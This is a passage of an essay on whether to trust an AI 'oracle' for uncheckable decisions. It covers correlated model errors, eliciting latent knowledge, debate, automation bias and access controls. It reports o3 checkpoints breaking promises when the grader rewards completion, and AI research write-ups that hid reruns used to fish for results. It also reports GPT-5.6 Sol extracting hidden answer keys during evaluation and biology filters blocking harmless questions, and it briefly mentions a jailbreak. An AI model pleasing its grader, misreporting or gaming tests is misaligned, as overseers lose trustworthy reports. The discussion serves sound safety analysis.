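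Goldman gives the condition for a second source, Y, to add anything to a first, X, that has endorsed a hypothesis H:

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H is true) > P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H is false).

A guru's blind follower fails this test, because the follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong. A second scientist who ran a separate experiment would usually pass it.

Language models fall somewhere between the follower and the scientist. They learn from much of the same text, and their developers use similar methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far nine models' errors overlapped when they judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

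9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so correct answers were sometimes outvoted. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

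Combining repeated answers from one model removes only its random variation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates, like guessing how many piano tuners work in a city. Each model's repeated answers scattered almost independently around its own average. But different models' averages were wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the method. The survey by Bao and colleagues found a similar uniformity in scientific hypotheses, with all the models neglecting null hypotheses.

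Choosing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open models. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both of two models accept, which equals

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10 and 5 percent, false agreement would be 0.5 percent if the errors were independent, and could be as high as 5 percent if they overlapped completely.

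Under one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Under another method, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A more accurate second model would generally help more than one that differs more from the first. When Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

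They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. They asked both models about each claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The minister could do this with "The plan will lower unemployment within five years" and its negation. Passing the test is weak evidence because a model can be consistently wrong. The method also catches fewer errors in a model that training has made better at avoiding contradictions.

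Disagreement is more useful. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and the minister knows where to look.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

So far we have assumed that the oracle answers as well as it can. But it might represent the truth internally and still report something else. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what its judge would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem using the example of a diamond in a vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center.

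Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by controlling a vault's many locks and defenses. Before the system acts, a component called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people prefer the sequences whose footage looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To forecast this footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore suggest training a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

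People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms. Another is a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
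|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief left a convincing fake | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If training contains only cases like the first two rows, both reporters score perfectly, so their scores don't determine which one training will produce. If people mistakenly label even one case from the last row "yes", the human simulator scores higher.

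One group of proposals submitted for the Alignment Research Center's prizes rewarded reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would use little of it. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers then vary a great deal without becoming more honest.

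Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training that judges systems only by their behavior, and does not favor one over another when they perform equally well, may produce a system that simulates its evaluator. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, as long as it would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training and they follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs as well as possible under that training is a simulator. The results also cover systems without goals, including Scientist AI.

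The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training also finds some solutions more easily than others, and an honest reporter might be the easier one to find, though nobody has shown that it is. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of judging only its answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read truth from this activity, and false agreement fell from 13.3 percent with written answers to 9.1 percent with probes. The probes were more accurate, but their errors overlapped at least as much as those of the written answers.

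An economic plan is like the case in the last row of the table. The oracle might have learned from old trade statistics that the plan would probably cause a banking crisis, but the minister's advisers would conclude from the text that it was prudent, so a simulator would call it prudent. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the point with a joke in which a model replies "All problems are caused by your outgroup" when asked for a superintelligent insight.

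### Grader-pleasing and overstated reports

Evidence suggests that training can push models in this direction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

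A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

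| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. This doesn't tell us how the released o3 behaves, because that model had safety training, and the experiments mainly covered coding. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trust an oracle on a question no grader can judge. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model will aim for what looks correct when its grader is flawed.

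A report can also overstate its findings without containing an outright falsehood. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a technique for training AI, each with 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The test compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

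The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good. In its working notes, Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described their mechanisms in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but the effect on a reader is the same. Owen and Bye discovered the problem because they could inspect the transcripts and compare the scores with a known method. The minister has no known result to compare with the plan.

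### Track records on checkable questions

The best records of an oracle's accuracy come from fields where answers are easy to check. If an oracle answers 300 randomly chosen questions of one kind without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on that kind of question is below about 1 percent. This calculation requires many questions of the same kind, so we can't use it for ten-year government plans, because no government has 300 finished ones to score.

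Fast progress also makes records go out of date, since last year's record belongs to a different model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A newer model may be better at both the task and gaming the test. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A record compiled without checking for such cheating would partly measure how well the model finds answer keys.

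### Calibrated probabilities

The minister could ask how likely each part of the plan is to work, rather than asking for a plain answer. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the claims given a 70 percent chance turn out to be true. Calibrated probabilities would let the minister distinguish a near certainty from a gamble. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative, though. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

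Encouraging evidence suggests that a model's stated probabilities reflect what its other behavior implies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about each case from many different responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive value a single stated probability captured. The share was over 90 percent in the best models and much lower in weak ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for whether a stated probability leaves out something the model knows. Researchers predict the truth first from the stated probability alone, then from that probability and the model's action together. Agents whose actions improve the prediction "know more than they say", in the paper's words.

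Like that test, measuring calibration requires cases where researchers know the truth. Suppose an oracle assigns 90 percent confidence to 1,000 claims, and 900 of them are true, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. People can check 800 of the claims and find that 760, or 95 percent, are true. They conclude that the oracle is slightly underconfident. But only 140 of the 200 claims they can't check, or 70 percent, are true, so the oracle is overconfident on the claims where people have to rely on its stated confidence.

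### Splitting an answer into steps

An answer that nobody can judge as a whole may consist of steps that people can judge. Computer-checked proofs are the most successful example. The steps in an economic plan might be assumptions that a higher sales tax will raise a certain sum, that people will retire later if the pension age rises, and that exporters will respond to a cheaper currency. Economists have evidence on each of these assumptions.

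Small error rates compound over many steps. If a plan needs 20 independent steps and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, all 20 are right only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. A plan that still works when a few steps fail is therefore worth more than one that needs every step.

Splitting works less well when the difficulty is in how the parts combine. Kosmos's statements, for example, were least reliable when they combined data with literature. The tax and pension estimates may each be sound if the other policy stays unchanged, but both may be wrong if the government changes everything at once. Checking the listed steps also can't reveal what the oracle left out, such as what happens if foreign lenders panic in the second year. The person checking the plan has to think of that or ask a system that has a reason to point it out.

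### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to supply that reason. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, with a reward for the winner. The judge may know much less than either system, but they hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one.

Debate can also greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose a plan rests on 10 claims, each of those on 10 more, and each of those on another 10, which makes 1,000 basic claims. The opponent disputes the weakest claim at each of the three levels, so the judge has to settle only one basic claim. If the opponent has picked well, a plan that survives is probably sound. The judge is in the same position as Goldman's novice watching two experts, except that the organizers can choose the rules and repeat the debate.

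Debate has had some success in experiments. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 percent to 76 percent. The debaters could quote the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine, so judges had some facts they could rely on. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped weaker model judges most on tasks like this, where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with the judge answering alone.

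When two AI systems debate whether lenders will panic, the dispute ends in a claim about the future that the judge can't verify, so the more persuasive debater may win. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another weakness in 2020. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument whose flaw neither side can find, and the honest opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Debate also doesn't correct errors that both systems share. If neither debater's training led it to doubt a popular theory of inflation, neither will challenge it, and the judge may take their silence for agreement.

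### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

With each remedy, people come to trust the oracle on questions they can check, then extend that trust to questions they can't. This is often reasonable with human experts. An engineer whose last 40 bridges are still standing probably understands bridges and will apply that understanding to the next one. The diamond example shows why the inference is riskier for an oracle, which could produce the same record by understanding economies or by predicting what its judges would accept.

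Only questions that expert judges would have answered wrongly can distinguish an honest oracle from one that repeats the judges' opinions. Suppose an oracle's record covers 1,000 questions whose answers later became known, and the judges would have answered 990 correctly. A system that repeated their opinions would score 99 percent. An honest system that was right 98 percent of the time would score lower, so people who chose by score would pick the imitator.

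A more informative test would therefore use questions on which most experts were confident and mistaken. For the minister, these might be reforms whose results surprised economists and came out after the oracle's training ended. Unpublished research can also be used. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents work on a question that a human study has already answered, so that people can compare the agents' work with the study. There would be much more reason to trust an oracle that often contradicted the experts and proved right than one that scored higher on easy questions.

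Passing such a test would still leave some doubt. If developers use the surprising cases as training data, the model may learn to imitate a better-informed judge, and the theorem by Friedl and colleagues applies again wherever that judge would be wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This might work, but nobody can supply examples from the ideal level, so this method also relies on the model extending a pattern beyond what people have checked.

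A skill learned on familiar material may also transfer poorly to unfamiliar material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on and about 0.65 on new datasets. People could check the answers in those datasets, so the drop might be larger on questions that nobody can check.

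The oracle's record is better evidence for some claims in the ten-year plan than for others. A forecast of next year's tax revenue resembles many that people have already scored, so a good record is a strong reason to believe it. However confident the oracle sounds, the minister should give far less credence to the claim that the new taxes, later pensions and cheaper currency will together restore growth within ten years, because the record contains almost nothing like it.

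## Acting on an answer and the risks of depending on the system

The finance minister doesn't have to believe all of a ten-year plan before acting on part of it. The government could raise the sales tax in one province for a year, and the receipts would be better evidence than anything the oracle wrote. If the results were bad, the government could reverse the increase. It can't test a devaluation this way, because the whole country shares one currency and foreign lenders would remember the devaluation long after the government reversed it. The minister needs less confidence in advance when the first step can be small and easy to reverse.

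### Starting small

Drug researchers usually give a new treatment to a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then perhaps thousands. A small trial limits the harm, but also how much researchers can learn. If none of 30 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. After 300 patients without one, it could be as high as about 1 percent, and after 3,000, about 0.1 percent. A clean result at one stage therefore justifies only going on to the next.

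Before the first patient takes the drug, the researchers should write down which results would end the trial, such as three serious reactions or no improvement after six months. One reason is that repeated testing makes a useless drug more likely to look effective. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance is 5 percent if researchers test the results once, but about 14 percent if they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first success. The other reason is that people who have spent a year on an idea get good at explaining away bad results, and an oracle will supply more explanations whenever they ask.

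The people who proposed the remedy shouldn't decide whether the trial has met its conditions. Many large drug trials have an independent committee that sees the results early and can recommend stopping. Reviewers of an oracle's proposal would do better to start from the published findings behind it than from the oracle's account, which may be more persuasive than the evidence warrants. A second model is a poor substitute for the committee because models share many errors.

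Patients can refuse to take part in a trial, and they should know that an AI system proposed the treatment and, if true, that nobody yet understands why it might work. People can't opt out of a public measure such as a sales tax, so these measures rely on elections and consultation, which are weaker forms of consent. Making a measure reversible also helps here, because people who never agreed to it can still vote to undo it.

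### Measures that can't start small

Some remedies can't be tried on a small scale first. A few spread by themselves. A gene drive, for example, is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring and could cross borders with the wild population. Other remedies act on something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere.

Solar geoengineering is an example of the second kind. In the best-studied version, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did much the same thing, and the world cooled by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or so. An oracle could recommend this method and be right about the cooling. The side effects, such as changes to the monsoon, are harder to determine, and a small trial can't reveal them because ordinary variation in the weather would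 hide them.

Even the cooling itself would be hard to detect. The world's average temperature varies by about 0.1°C from year to year for natural reasons. If a trial cools the planet by d degrees, and the years vary independently, the average cooling reaches twice its standard error after

n = (2 × 0.1 / d)² years.

A cooling of 0.1°C would take four years to detect, 0.05°C would take 16 years, and 0.01°C would take 400. Halving the size of the trial quadruples its length. Real trials would take longer still, because warm and cool years come in runs, and rainfall in any one region varies much more than the global temperature. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that, for this reason, nobody can test the climate's response without nearly full deployment.

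Stopping also carries a risk, even though the droplets would fall out within a year or two. If greenhouse gases had kept building up while the droplets were in use, most of the warming they had masked would return within a decade or two. After 30 years of use, following a stopping rule might do more damage than the side effect that triggered it.

It is also unclear who could consent. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a balloon test flight over northern Sweden that would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Supporters of the research could reply that stopping it left the world less informed and no safer. Still, if researchers couldn't get consent for that flight, consent for a program that changes everyone's weather seems unlikely.

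All this raises the standard of evidence. Let B be the benefit if a measure works, L the harm if it doesn't, and p the probability that it works. On average, acting beats not acting if pB > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (B + L).

In a small drug trial, a success might do 19 times as much good as a failure would do harm, so a 5 percent chance of success is enough to go ahead. If the failure of a global measure would do nine times as much harm as its success would do good, the chance of success has to exceed 90 percent. Without a trial, most of that confidence has to come from studies of volcanoes, climate models and laboratory work on the droplets.

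This doesn't always favor doing nothing. B and L are both measured against what would otherwise happen, and unchecked warming is also global and irreversible. If warming became bad enough that B equaled L, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. People who disagree about geoengineering often disagree about how bad the alternative is, and more evidence about the droplets won't resolve that disagreement.

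### How often people follow wrong answers

Trials also protect people from trusting the oracle too much, which recent experiments suggest they are prone to do. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first study, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others.

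| | Answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8 percent |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0 percent |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5 percent |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 percent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. A fairer measure is the drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points.

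People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not drop significantly when it gave them more wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's third study, half of the 450 participants got small cash bonuses and were told immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 percent, still less than half.

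Feedback mattered even more in the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed the reliable one 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent.

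People were easier to mislead when they were unsure. The first experiment ended with a question each participant had felt unsure about. By then, one group had watched the assistant get four questions in a row wrong, and 61 percent of them still adopted its answer. They knew it was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. The researchers had told it to persuade people and allowed it to lie, so this is close to a worst case. But people usually consult an oracle about things they are unsure of, and often nobody can tell them afterwards whether it was right.

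Professional experience only partly protects people from a system's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and that of the inexperienced ones fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

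Training doctors about AI did not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given sound ones.

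In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more general skepticism toward an AI advisor would have made participants' results worse. The advisor was wrong 25 percent of the time, and participants followed about 61 percent of its wrong advice. But they also rejected about 28 percent of its correct advice. Their own choices were right at most 64 percent of the time, while always following the advisor would have been right 75 percent of the time. More detailed advice changed how often they followed it but did not help them tell good advice from bad. They needed a way to find out when the advisor was wrong, and a trial of the advice provides one.

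### Illusions of understanding

Two years before Shaw and Nave measured the rise in confidence, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett had warned of something similar. Their 2024 paper in *Nature* describes several roles that scientists imagine for AI. One, which they call the Oracle, would search and summarize a literature too large for anyone to read and suggest new hypotheses. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who trust such a system may produce more while understanding less, and may not notice.

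"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" describes three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something deeply because an explanation is at hand, as people often mistake others' knowledge for their own. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones AI tools can handle. And they may think the tool has no point of view, although it reflects the data and the people behind it. A field whose members all share these illusions becomes a monoculture, and its members then have trouble seeing what they have missed.

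Scientists have always depended on work they don't understand, but with an oracle it's possible that nobody understands it. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. Few of them could have explained all of it, though at least one of them understood each part.

Another reply is that a remedy can work before anyone understands it. Doctors used aspirin for over 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and patients were right to take it. This seems to me the best reply where a trial can measure the outcome. It is much weaker for a measure like geoengineering, where we would have to rely on understanding instead of a trial. Even with aspirin, knowing the mechanism helped doctors find its use in preventing heart attacks.

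AI's results can also increase understanding. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, usually starting from probability theory as Erdős had. GPT-5.4 Pro took another route and found a proof less than a page long. The mathematician Jared Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for the most elegant argument possible, and people can learn from such a proof. The mathematician and writer David Bessis is more worried about proofs that a computer can verify but people can't follow. François Charton of the company AxiomMath replies that software can translate those proofs back into sketches that people can read. The sketches would increase understanding only if people read them.

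### Widening or narrowing the search

Some data now support Messeri and Crockett's worry about monocultures. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify research that had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics, and engagement between scientists was 22 percent lower. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws research towards the areas with the most data.

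The benefits to individuals may partly reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories probably adopt it first. The narrowing is small. The papers also go back decades, so most of the AI in them classified images or fitted data, and very little proposed hypotheses. A tool that needs a large dataset would pull people towards large datasets. A search for missing connections doesn't need one, and is meant to connect fields whose researchers ignore each other's work.

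An oracle could narrow science if it gives everyone the same answers. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, argue that AI can search far more of the possible hypotheses than human intuition would, but warn that methods will become less diverse when many groups consult the same models. If 100 laboratories each ask an oracle for ten drugs to test against a disease, and it gives all of them its top ten, they will test only ten drugs in total. If it instead gives each laboratory ten at random from its top 1,000, they will test about 634 different drugs. These drugs will be less promising on average, but an error in the ranking will be less likely to make all 100 laboratories miss a drug that works.

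James Evans, who co-authored Hao's study documenting the narrowing, also helped design a tool to counter it, the program with a dial for "alien" hypotheses. I expect an oracle left at its defaults to narrow the search, because models tend to favor familiar ideas and each laboratory has a reason to ask for the idea most likely to succeed. To widen it, funders or developers would have to deliberately spread the candidates out.

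Jimenez and colleagues also describe a slower danger. If AI makes it less worthwhile to spend years mastering a subject, fewer people will do so, and there may be nobody left who can recognize an important answer or a bad one.

### When authors may not understand their own results

Theoretical computer science already has to deal with this. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the field's leading conferences. Its *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it significantly easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that conference-quality work done almost entirely by AI is becoming more common.

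The organizers adopted new rules for 2027, which they describe as experiments:

- An author may appear on at most five submissions. All authors must be human, and they are responsible for the work.
- Submissions carry the authors' names and are public.
- One of the authors must present the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but they have to disclose substantive use.

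The video is the most unusual requirement. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for evidence that the authors understand the work, including the main difficulties and how they overcame them. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, so the conference may turn away a correct solution to an important problem.

This is defensible because a conference exists partly so that people can ask questions, and a speaker who can't answer them is of little use to the audience. Rejection also doesn't suppress the result, since every paper must already be public. But the video is a fairly weak test, because an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote and wouldn't face unexpected questions. A short live interview would be harder to fake, though 99 committee members could hardly conduct one for every paper.

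Even with these rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 it expected and about twice the 800 or so it received in each of the two previous years. There might have been more without the limit of five, so the total doesn't show that the limit failed. Authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027.

A hospital or ministry could borrow the idea by having whoever proposes a remedy explain it to a specialist and answer questions, without the oracle's help, before a trial begins. A proposer who can't do this may still have a good remedy, but will probably be slow to notice if the trial starts to go wrong.

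### Harmful connections

A search for missing connections can also find dangerous ones. Two papers may each be harmless and pass any review that considers them separately, yet together help someone do serious damage. Obscurity delays some weapons as well as cures, and an oracle reduces both delays.

The oracle usually can't distinguish people with good intentions from everyone else, so the obvious precaution of helping only the well-intentioned is hard to apply. In an everyday example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed the tactics when someone claimed to expect such treatment and asked what to watch for.

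Mattsson and colleagues then prove that, under certain assumptions, the problem has no complete solution. They model a defender and an attacker who have opposed interests and can both read the oracle's advice. The attacker can compute at least as much as the defender. If the oracle always gives the defender enough information to find the best defense, the attacker can find that defense too and use it to work out the best attack fairly easily. An oracle that fully helps the defender in every case therefore can't keep the best attack from the attacker in any case.

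A simpler example in the same paper shows the value of keeping the oracle's advice secret. A treasure lies in one of two places, and two players each choose one to search. If both or neither find it, each gets half. When neither knows where it is, each gets half on average. If the oracle tells only the defender the location, the defender's average rises to three quarters. If both learn it, each gets half, the same average as when neither knew.

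The result applies to conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most medical questions aren't like that, since nobody gains when patients with Raynaud's stay ill. Even in a conflict, the oracle can sometimes help the defender by revealing only facts the attacker can't use. The proof also assumes that the oracle has no information about who is asking, so Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users, which some developers already do.

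### Who may ask, and who chooses the questions

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards removed, and at first it went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

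Someone soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, which prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both versions returned by July 1 with a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The biology safeguards also stopped almost every biology question, including harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote its rules in August and cut these interventions by about 85 percent.

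Anthropic was strict because its tests found that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. But the same knowledge is often useful in medicine. Constantin notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. An oracle might find more connections like the one behind captopril, but a filter that blocks questions about toxins could prevent that. The relaxed rules still restrict some work in toxicology and virology, so they might also stop a search for phages that make resistant bacteria treatable.

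By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offered the less restricted version to organizations that apply and show that they do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. This puts into practice the screening that Mattsson and colleagues suggest. An attacker can still pretend to be a defender, but has to keep up the pretense through an application. The requirement leaves out people without an organization behind them, such as a doctor studying a rare disease alone. Evidence from problem-solving contests suggests that such outsiders sometimes succeed where a field's own experts have failed.

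The case for wide access is that more people will ask about more problems, including ones that no company or government cares about, and more people will notice when the answers are wrong. It also keeps a few organizations from having an advantage over everyone else. The case against is that one misuse in biology could kill more people than many good answers would save. A developer that widens access gradually can withdraw it when something goes wrong, but it can't take back a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once it has published them. This seems a strong reason to widen access in stages for dangerous areas of biology, though it is a poor reason to restrict questions about blood viscosity or old trade statistics.

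Restricting access gives power to whoever sets the restrictions. Mattsson and colleagues point out that any real system has limited computing power, so someone has already decided which users it serves. If that choice depends on who pays, an oracle will spend more time on baldness than on diseases of the poor, much as drug companies have. Its owner can also see what everyone else is asking, put its own questions first and decline to publish the answers. Developers could reduce this power by reserving some of the system's capacity for questions chosen by an outside panel or drawn by lottery from public proposals. They could also publish a list of the kinds of questions they refuse.
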